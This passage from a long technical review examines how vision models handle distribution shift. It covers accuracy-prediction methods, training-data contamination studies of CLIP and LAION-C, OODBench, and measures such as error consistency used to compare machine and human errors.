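Most methods worked on distorted CIFAR images, the kind of shift used in most earlier tests. They mostly failed on the last three sets, whose images come from a group that breaks a correlation in the training data. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women. Networks label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. If the networks all use gender as a shortcut for hair color, they will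 also agree with one another on the wrong label.

The last three sets are small, with only 180 images for CelebA, and the researchers had 30 models for each. Sampling error explains some of the low correlations, but it can't easily explain strongly negative ones. One method had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards. To check whether dividing the data into groups caused the failures, the researchers predicted accuracy separately for each class in PACS, where the groups don't depend on a misleading correlation. Five methods that could run on single classes did well on average, so the division was probably not the cause.

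### Estimates from the original source alone

Some researchers try to predict robustness before any images from the new setting exist. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) proposes a score that rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related images and different outputs to unrelated ones. Related images are of the same patient at different times for chest X-rays, and from the same class for ImageNet. The score is 1 − V/R, where V is the average squared difference between the model's outputs for related pairs and R is the same average for random pairs. If V is a fifth of R, the model scores 0.8.

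They tested the score on 44 chest X-ray models, nearly all trained or fitted on images from the US National Institutes of Health. The table compares how well the score and each model's area under the curve (AUC) on held-out images ranked the models' performance on four other collections.

| Shifted test set | Rank correlation with STAMP | Rank correlation with held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam | 0.855 | 0.861 |
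| CheXpert, from Stanford | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA, pneumonia only | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

The held-out score was slightly better on average, so these results support accuracy on the line at least as much as STAMP. Both measures did much better than ATC, which averaged 0.380 even though it uses images from the new hospitals. Both did badly on the pneumonia set, probably because the measures covered many diseases and the test covered only one. Using only the models' outputs for pneumonia raised STAMP's correlation there to 0.663.

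STAMP does add some information. On the first three sets, it correlated at 0.41 to 0.51 with how far models lay above or below the accuracy line, which is close to effective robustness. Across 27 ImageNet models, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and 0.905 to 0.940 on four other shifted sets, including ImageNet-C. These correlations partly reflect ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but correlations of 0.66 to 0.95 remained after the researchers controlled for it.

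A consistent shortcut can still get a high score. In the stars-and-moons data, a network that always answered "star" or "moon" with complete certainty would score 1 whether it used location or shape, because either rule gives the same output for every picture in a class.

Measures of a network's internal activity can differ even when the outputs are the same. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked at the layer just before the final classification. It describes each image by a list of numbers, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured each cloud's effective dimension D, its radius R and a third quantity, its utility Ψ, which is low when the network has compressed the cloud excessively. With P classes, the number of dimensions needed to keep the clouds apart under random projection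 is

N = P × D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)).

A lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but networks with low D and Ψ did worse when they had to learn new classes. The researchers suspect that such networks have specialised too much and rely on a small set of features.

To test this on published models, they took architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained parameters, the newer of which always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For each set, they froze the network, trained a new final layer on nine other datasets, and compared the results. In the 126 comparisons where D and Ψ favoured the same set, that set did better 92 times (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

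The prediction's success rate varied between architectures. Eight of the 14 architectures in the main comparison belong to the RegNet family, and the prediction was right for these in 58 of 72 cases (81%). It was right in 34 of 54 cases (63%) for the other six, and in only 5 of 18 (28%) for the two largest vision transformers.

The test also used an unusual kind of shift, because the classes were new and each network received some training on them. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on distorted images of familiar classes, without retraining them, held-out accuracy was the best predictor.

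## What counts as out of distribution for models trained on web data

A shifted test set can show how a model handles unfamiliar images only if the images are unfamiliar to that model. An image is out of distribution only relative to a particular training set. A network trained only on ImageNet has seen mostly photographs, so sketches are new to it. But developers now train models on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, which include many sketches. Developers often keep the training set private, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

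A model can therefore score higher on an old shifted test set because it has learned a more general rule, or because it has trained on images like those in the test. Training on similar images can raise the score a lot, as the experiments on noisy images showed.

A test set can also differ in distribution from the training data without containing a new kind of image. ImageNet-Sketch consists entirely of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects. If one web image in a hundred is a sketch, the two distributions are very different, yet a collection of 400 million web images would contain four million sketches.

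### Removing the closest matches

CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, does much better on ImageNet-Sketch than networks trained on ImageNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated whether close matches between CLIP's training data and the test images explain this. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images on which other researchers had trained an open version of CLIP. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

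To measure similarity, they used a CLIP network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images with lists u and v is

s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-identical match. This correlation doesn't prove that the matches helped, because typical drawings of common objects may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

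The researchers therefore changed the training data. They removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet and removed every web image that resembled the test image more than that match did. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images. The table shows the accuracy of four such models.

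| Training images removed | Number removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

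Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 percentage points, although they made up only about 4% of the data. The close matches therefore helped, but most of the accuracy remained. The network scored 68.3% on photographs and 44.8% on sketches. We would expect a network with that accuracy on photographs to score only about 14% on sketches if it followed the accuracy line for networks trained on ImageNet.

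If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs from the training data but could leave sketches of cats. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having trained on any. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this limit. To remove every sketch, they would have needed a nearly perfect sketch detector and a rule for whether to count tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs as sketches.

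### Removing a whole kind of image

A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), drew two separate sets from LAION, one of about 57 million natural images and one of about 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The researchers trained CLIP models on between 4 million and 57 million of the natural images. They compared each model with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions.

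They divided the first model's accuracy by the second's. If the model trained without renditions scored 30% and the other 50%, the ratio would be 0.6. The models trained without renditions generalised significantly worse at every size. The two training sets in each comparison were the same size, so a smaller training set can't explain the difference.

Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches, but training on renditions in general matters a great deal. CLIP can apply what it learned from some sketches to others that are not close copies. Its high score on ImageNet-Sketch is much weaker evidence of how well it handles kinds of image missing from its training data.

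### Artificial distortions

Another approach is to make images so strange that the web is unlikely to contain many like them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions for this purpose, each with five levels of intensity:

- **Mosaic:** small pictures with similar average colours replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** parts of the image move sideways and its colour channels separate.
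- **Vertical lines:** short coloured strokes replace the original pixels.
- **Geometric shapes:** 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover parts of the image.
- **Stickers:** 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover parts of the image.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker.

They applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. This gave 131,040 test images (273 × 16 × 6 × 5). They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. Nineteen people also classified 600 images each, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds and then having 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would give about 6%.

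| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
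| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers, beat the best people overall. They were far ahead on the last three distortions, but the best people did slightly better on mosaics and glitched images. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in each row is the best of about six people and is not the same person throughout. People might also have done better with more time.

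The models may have done well on some images without recognising the object. The stickers covered about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the visible background, which would be a shortcut if the models were meant to recognise the object.

The models also made different mistakes from people. To measure this, the researchers calculated error consistency,

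κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 60% of the time, e is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If they agree in this sense on 70% of the images, κ is 0.375. A value of 1 would mean that they erred on exactly the same images. Between models and people, κ never exceeded about 0.45.

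### Whether LAION-C is really new to the models

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, they easily found images with similar distortions. This is good evidence that blur, snow and compression are no longer new to models trained on LAION, but it doesn't show that LAION-C's distortions are new to them. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established styles, and a public program inspired LAION-C's glitch effect.

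Their second argument is that models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. But lower accuracy doesn't show that the distortions are new to the models, since a model can struggle to recognize heavily covered objects however many it has seen. The test was also bound to be difficult, because the researchers chose distortions that challenged models and adjusted them until the accuracy of either people or a medium-sized vision transformer fell to chance at the highest intensity.

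In a more informative experiment, the researchers took a large vision transformer trained on LAION and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted images. The table shows the model's accuracy at the highest distortion intensity. It omits geometric shapes and stickers because the paper gives conflicting scores for them.

| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
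| Mosaic | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Glitched | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Vertical lines | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 56.6% | 92.5% |

The distorted images still contained enough information for a correct answer, but the model had not learned to use it. We would expect this if the distortions were absent from its training data, though further training could also help with distortions that were present but rare.

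The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's internal features. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Measured using features from a CLIP network, LAION-C was farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at a distance of about 70 compared with about 40.

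The result depends on which features the network extracts. Suppose a network has one feature for fine detail and one for layout, and only their means change. A test set that shifts the fine-detail mean by 6 and the layout mean by 2 has a distance of 36 + 4 = 40. One that shifts them by 3 and 8 has a distance of 9 + 64 = 73. With a network that responded half as strongly to layout, the distances would be 37 and 25, which reverses the order. The argument would be stronger if several very different networks gave the same result.

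FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss rare matches. If 0.1% of two billion training images resembled a LAION-C distortion, a model would have trained on two million such images, yet they would hardly affect LAION's averages. The nearest-match search from the CLIP study is better suited to finding them, although it too depends on the network that measures similarity.

LAION-C is probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C is, but the evidence doesn't show that any of its six distortions is absent from their training data.

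Even if all six are new, success on them may be weak evidence of how well a model works in practice. Users will rarely photograph animals through a mosaic of other pictures, and a model that copes with stickers may still fail on images from a new hospital. LAION-C also ranks models in much the same way as ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

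### Hard photographs and shifted photographs

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unfamiliar material in ordinary photographs. They argue that training captions mostly describe the main objects in a picture, so a VLM may learn little about objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. They call such objects semantically out of distribution, even when their type is common.

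The photographs came from two general collections, COCO and LVIS, and two driving collections, nuScenes and Cityscapes. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each labelled object's name matched its photograph. A model flagged an object if the object's score was below 0.05 or if another category scored higher. As written, the second condition flags all but one of the objects in any photograph that shows several. People then checked a sample of the flagged objects.

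The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a photograph contains an object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also used randomly chosen photograph-category pairs that had not met the criteria. The table shows the accuracy of six of the ten VLMs tested, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | No flag | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
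|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on items flagged by both models to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged items to 78.1%.

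The models' poor performance on the flagged objects doesn't show that the objects are out of distribution. The selection rule picks objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly with their names, so we would expect other models to do poorly on them too, especially since some of the tested VLMs use a CLIP network to process images. Choosing the hardest photographs from a familiar source lowers accuracy without introducing any new kind of image.

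Lin and colleagues justify the rule with information theory. For an image x and a description c, the pointwise mutual information is

log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))].

This quantity is high when an image and a description occur together more often than chance would predict. The researchers prove that, for a perfectly trained CLIP-style model, the score equals this quantity multiplied by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the image. Real models only approximate this. Even for a perfect model, a low score would mean that the description seldom goes with such an image, not that such images are missing from the training data.

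They also checked training data directly. They applied the same selection rule to COCO's training photographs, then looked for the flagged objects in the text paired with those photographs when 50 open VLMs were trained. For 49 of the 50 models, they concluded with 95% confidence that the text mentioned at most 5% of the objects. This supports the claim that training text rarely mentions incidental objects. But all 50 models had trained on COCO photographs, and the same objects could have appeared prominently in other photographs. In a further test, the flagged training and benchmark items had nearly the same distribution, as expected of two samples from one source.

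The researchers built a second set from COCO objects that were difficult for an object detector, to show that the flagged items are more than just hard. Across nine VLMs, accuracy fell by 6 to 33 percentage points on the detector's set and by 12 to 28 points on the flagged items, averaging about 19 points on each. Models with large drops on one set tended to have smaller drops on the other. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged items, about 4%, also appeared in the detector's set.

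These differences show that the two methods select different kinds of difficulty, but not that one kind lies outside the training distribution, since a detector and an image-caption model can easily have trouble with different objects. *OODBench* is better evidence that VLMs overlook incidental objects than that those objects are out of distribution. Overlooking them is a serious fault in a driving system in either case.

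### Comparing the remedies

Filtered retraining gives the strongest evidence about exposure, because researchers change what a model has seen and measure the effect. It also takes a lot of computing. Even the small CLIP models in the 2023 study each took several days to train on eight processors, and few outside researchers could do this with the largest models. The result also depends on how well the filter finds the relevant images and on what the researchers count as one kind of image.

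When developers disclose a model's training data, researchers can search it for copies and close matches of test images without retraining the model. A match shows that the model could have learned from a similar image, but not how much that image helped. A search that finds no match is convincing only if it would have recognised one. Many developers release a model without a full list of its training data. Of the 93 open VLMs that Lin and colleagues considered for their check, only 50 had sufficiently documented data and had used COCO.

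New synthetic images are the most practical option when the training data are secret. Researchers can produce them easily and control exactly what changes, as in the spiral tests of line tracing, but they can't be sure that a model has never seen anything similar. Once the images are published, developers can also train on them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but outsiders can't check whether developers who keep their training data secret comply. Keeping new images private avoids this problem until their makers release them or send them to a company that keeps the images it receives.

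## What a failure or a success on a shifted test shows

A network that scores 99% on held-out images and 55% on a shifted set may still have the ability the shifted set was meant to test, because something else may have kept the network from using it. An image may lose detail when a program shrinks it to fit the network, the permitted answers may not include a suitable one, or a model may run out of time. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored low on difficult path-tracing questions mostly because it didn't finish many of them, although those it did finish may have been the easier ones.

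### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity inside a system, from performance, what the system does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to linguistics in 1965. For example, fluent speakers of English get lost in a sentence with many nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to neural networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

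He takes his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but did not learn the grammar.

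Firestone recommends comparing people and networks by giving networks human limits, giving people the networks' limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Much of his evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Many of these alterations are too small for people to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore looked for alterations that still fooled networks after the image passed through a model of the human retina. To make these networks label a cat "dog", the researchers had to add visible doglike features, and people who were shown the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

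Networks also confidently label some patterns that look meaningless, such as one labeled "crossword puzzle". A person could describe that pattern as stripes on a swirling background, but the network has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the network's labels, they picked the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. The fixed list therefore explains some of the strange answers, though agreement above chance can still be far from complete.

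Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think the difference between networks and people is more fundamental. They classify a picture that resembles both a cat and a dog as ambiguous, not adversarial. They made a ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" by changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range, and they conjecture that no change this small could fool a person in the same way. Nobody has proved this, and the usual methods for finding such changes don't work on people.

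Another of Firestone's examples is weaker. He argues that convolutional networks could classify by shape all along, because they did so after training on images with misleading textures. But that training changed the networks' parameters, so their later success doesn't show that the original networks could already do this.

Researchers could also use the distinction to excuse any failure by blaming an unnamed limit. To avoid this, they can name the limit and check whether removing it raises the score. The closed-contour study tested the decision threshold this way and found that it did not explain the network's failure on white lines.

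Even a failure that survives such checks may apply only to the networks tested. Firestone considered the same-different problems a case of missing competence, because the images were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Larger networks and different training later produced much better results. But performance may be all that matters to someone who uses a network. If a clinic's images are too blurred for the network, patients get wrong results even if the network would have succeeded on sharper images.

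### Five points to check

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for comparing people and machines:

1. **Isolate the property of interest.** People and networks differ in many ways at once. A specially restricted network, such as BagNet with its small patches, can help to show the effect of one property.
2. **Align the conditions.** Viewing time, instructions and previous experience can all affect the scores, so researchers should match them where possible and report the differences that remain.
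3. **Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms.** If a network with feedback connections solves a task, feedback may be one of several ways to solve it.
4. **Test how far the finding generalises.** A mechanism that matters for one task or dataset may not matter for another.
5. **Resist human bias.** Observers readily see fear or aggression in the movements of very simple vehicles, and they may likewise assume that a successful network works as they do.

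The rotating snakes illusion, a still picture that appears to turn, illustrates the third point. Other researchers reproduced the illusion in a neural network. In people, the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, which the network did not have, so the effect must have had a different cause in the network.

### The recognition gap

The second point on the checklist was decisive in a dispute about cropped photographs. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped a picture or lowered its resolution until most people could no longer recognise the object. Recognition dropped sharply at the last step, and the size of this drop is called the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise the smallest recognisable crop and 20% recognise the next one down, the gap is 0.7.

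| Who chose the crops | Who had to recognise them | Average recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Machine-vision programs | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |

Ullman and colleagues measured the first two values and concluded that people use features and processes critical for recognition that the programs lack. But the crops marked the limit of human recognition, and a program's limit could differ. Funke and colleagues therefore selected crops using BagNet-33's own predictions. At each step, they kept the smaller version to which the network assigned the highest probability of the correct label, and they stopped when this probability fell below 0.5 for every smaller version. The network then showed a very sharp drop, even though they measured it against the best of the unrecognised crops and the 2016 study had used the worst.

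The search guarantees that the probability crosses 0.5, but not that it falls by 0.99. Still, the network's gap can't be compared directly with the human one, because the human figures are shares of a group of people, while BagNet's are probabilities assigned by a single network. A network whose probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 will show a sharp drop wherever its answer changes.

The result undermines the 2016 conclusion, because a network can have a sharp limit of its own, but it doesn't show that people and networks rely on the same details. In another study, people showed only a small gap on machine-selected crops. The 2016 reasoning would absurdly imply that people lack features critical for recognition.

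### What a high score rules out

A high score on a shifted test shows that the images contained enough information for correct answers and that the network could use it. But as the stars-and-moons experiment showed, the score excludes only those decision rules that would have failed the test.

Suppose a network is trained to classify photographs by whether a car park's barrier is up or down. In the training photographs, a car is waiting whenever the barrier is down, and a lamp is red when the barrier is down and green when it is up. The designer suspects that the network relies on the waiting car, and makes a shifted test set in which cars appear at random.

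| Rule | Held-out images | Cars at random | Cars and lamp colours at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a waiting car | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Read the lamp | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Look at the barrier's arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network scores 100% when cars appear at random, so it doesn't rely on them. But suppose that before the test, the designer gave the car rule a probability of 50%, the lamp rule 30% and the arm rule 20%. Excluding the car rule raises the lamp rule to 60% and the arm rule to 40%. The success has doubled the probability of the arm rule, which is the intended one, but the lamp rule is still more likely.

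Randomising the lamp as well would distinguish the two remaining rules. Even then, a perfect score would not exclude another rule the designer had overlooked, such as one based on the arm's shadow.

### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted a measure of agreement between human raters to compare answers image by image. The resulting measure, error consistency, is κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. For observers with accuracies a and b, e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The LAION-C paper also used error consistency.

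If two observers are each right on 80% of images, they would agree in this sense on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of images by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. The table compares this pair with others of the same accuracy, using 100 images.

| Pair of observers | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on exactly the same images | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
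| The pair in the example | 68 | 24 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| No errors in common | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

Every observer in the table has 80% accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish the pairs. In a pair, one observer might fail on dark pictures and the other on small objects, which would suggest that they depend on different information.

A high κ doesn't prove that two observers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list. They treat a κ of zero as a sign of different methods, which assumes that the errors are not just random slips. Two people with the same method who sometimes pressed the wrong button would also have a κ near zero. The agreement between people on the same images is therefore an essential comparison.

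The researchers compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.33 between people and 0.62 between networks, but was close to zero between networks and people. They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network that imitates the design of the visual cortex and scored very well on Brain-Score. Its κ was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like the other network's than like people's.

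These networks are now old. In the larger 2021 comparison, networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on altered pictures, and two did better than people overall. But according to Wichmann and Geirhos, even the best of the 52 networks agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another.

### How errors change as distortions grow

Two observers' errors are hard to compare when both are nearly always right, and uninformative when both are guessing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore grouped distortions by how difficult they were for people. It reused the images and human answers from the 2021 comparison, which provided 65 combinations of distortion and strength.

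To put these on one scale, they converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), and calculated

Δ = (L − L₀) / s₀,

where L is the mean logit on the distorted images, L₀ is the mean on undistorted images, and s₀ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. With the study's values of 2.14 for L₀ and 0.28 for s₀, a distortion that lowers human accuracy to 70% has a Δ of (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. The same value means the same loss for people, whether the cause is blur or low contrast.

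The scores fell into four groups: hardly any change, moderate difficulty, high difficulty, and extreme difficulty, where people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of their rankings. For the moderate and high groups, they combined error consistency with a measure of how often two observers gave the same wrong label, and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

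| Difficulty for people | Models whose errors were closest to people's | Models whose errors were less close |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Models trained on images and captions; convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| High | Models trained on images and captions; vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Testing at only one level of difficulty would have given a misleading ranking of transformers and convolutional networks. Under strong blur and strong uniform noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell almost to zero. None of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

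The cause of these differences is less certain. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while models such as CLIP were trained on far larger collections, so the training data may matter as much as the architecture or the captions. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Each distorted condition had only four human participants.

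The scale measures how hard images are for people, not how far they are from a model's training data. An image can be hard for people but familiar to a model, or the reverse. The study therefore helps researchers compare errors fairly, but it can't show which images are out of distribution for a given model.

### Human vision as the standard

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to using good predictions as evidence that networks work like human vision. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although they work differently. They argue that to find out how a network recognises objects, researchers need controlled experiments that change a suspected cause, such as texture, and measure the effect. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score instead average a model's predictions over many kinds of image,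 which hides the effect of any particular change.

Dujmović and colleagues tested a popular measure of similarity between networks and brains. To compute it, researchers show both systems the same images, measure how different each system's responses are for every pair of images, and correlate the two sets of differences. Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels revealed the class, and compared it with recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. By placing the patches far apart for classes that produced very different responses in the monkey, they raised the correlation to the level of networks trained on ordinary photographs. A network that relied on the patches could therefore score as high on this measure as one that didn't.

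Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost no findings from psychology. One reply is that a controlled experiment can also mislead if its conditions are unfair. Firestone points out that a small child would probably get a low behavioural Brain-Score despite having a human brain. A network may likewise fail to reproduce a psychological finding for a reason unrelated to that finding.

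Another reply is that we may be judging models against an inflated idea of human competence, a mistake that Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Measuring people under the same test conditions avoids it. People were wrong on about half of the LAION-C images, for example, so a model that scored 60% would have been doing well.

These replies are good reasons to run better experiments, but they don't show that prediction is enough evidence of a shared mechanism. Wichmann and Geirhos take a middle position: they want a model of human vision to predict people's answers to individual images and help explain them, but they accept that a system as complex as vision may have no simple model. They judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

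Besides the differences in errors, Wichmann and Geirhos cite an experiment with unusual viewpoints. Most of the networks tested correctly identified 70% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but fewer than 20% of objects seen from unusual viewpoints that people seemed to find easy. The researchers had searched for viewpoints that would fool networks, so the results overstate how often an unusual viewpoint causes errors. Wichmann and Geirhos call any such verdict a snapshot in time, and theirs predates the models of 2026.

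None of this settles whether machine vision should work like human vision. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish a model, which embodies a theory of the thing it represents, from a tool, which is only a means to an end. Networks that predict protein shapes are valuable tools whether or not they resemble anything in the brain. The 2024 paper *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* similarly separates the question of how to assess language models' capacities fairly from the question of whether those capacities should be human-like.

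Xu and colleagues consider human-like errors useful in practice because people can predict and understand them more easily. But when a machine checks a person's work, it can be more useful for the machine to make different errors from the person. Suppose a doctor and a network each miss 10% of tumours. Together they still miss 10% if they miss the same ones, but only 1% if their errors are unrelated, although someone then has to resolve the cases on which they disagree.
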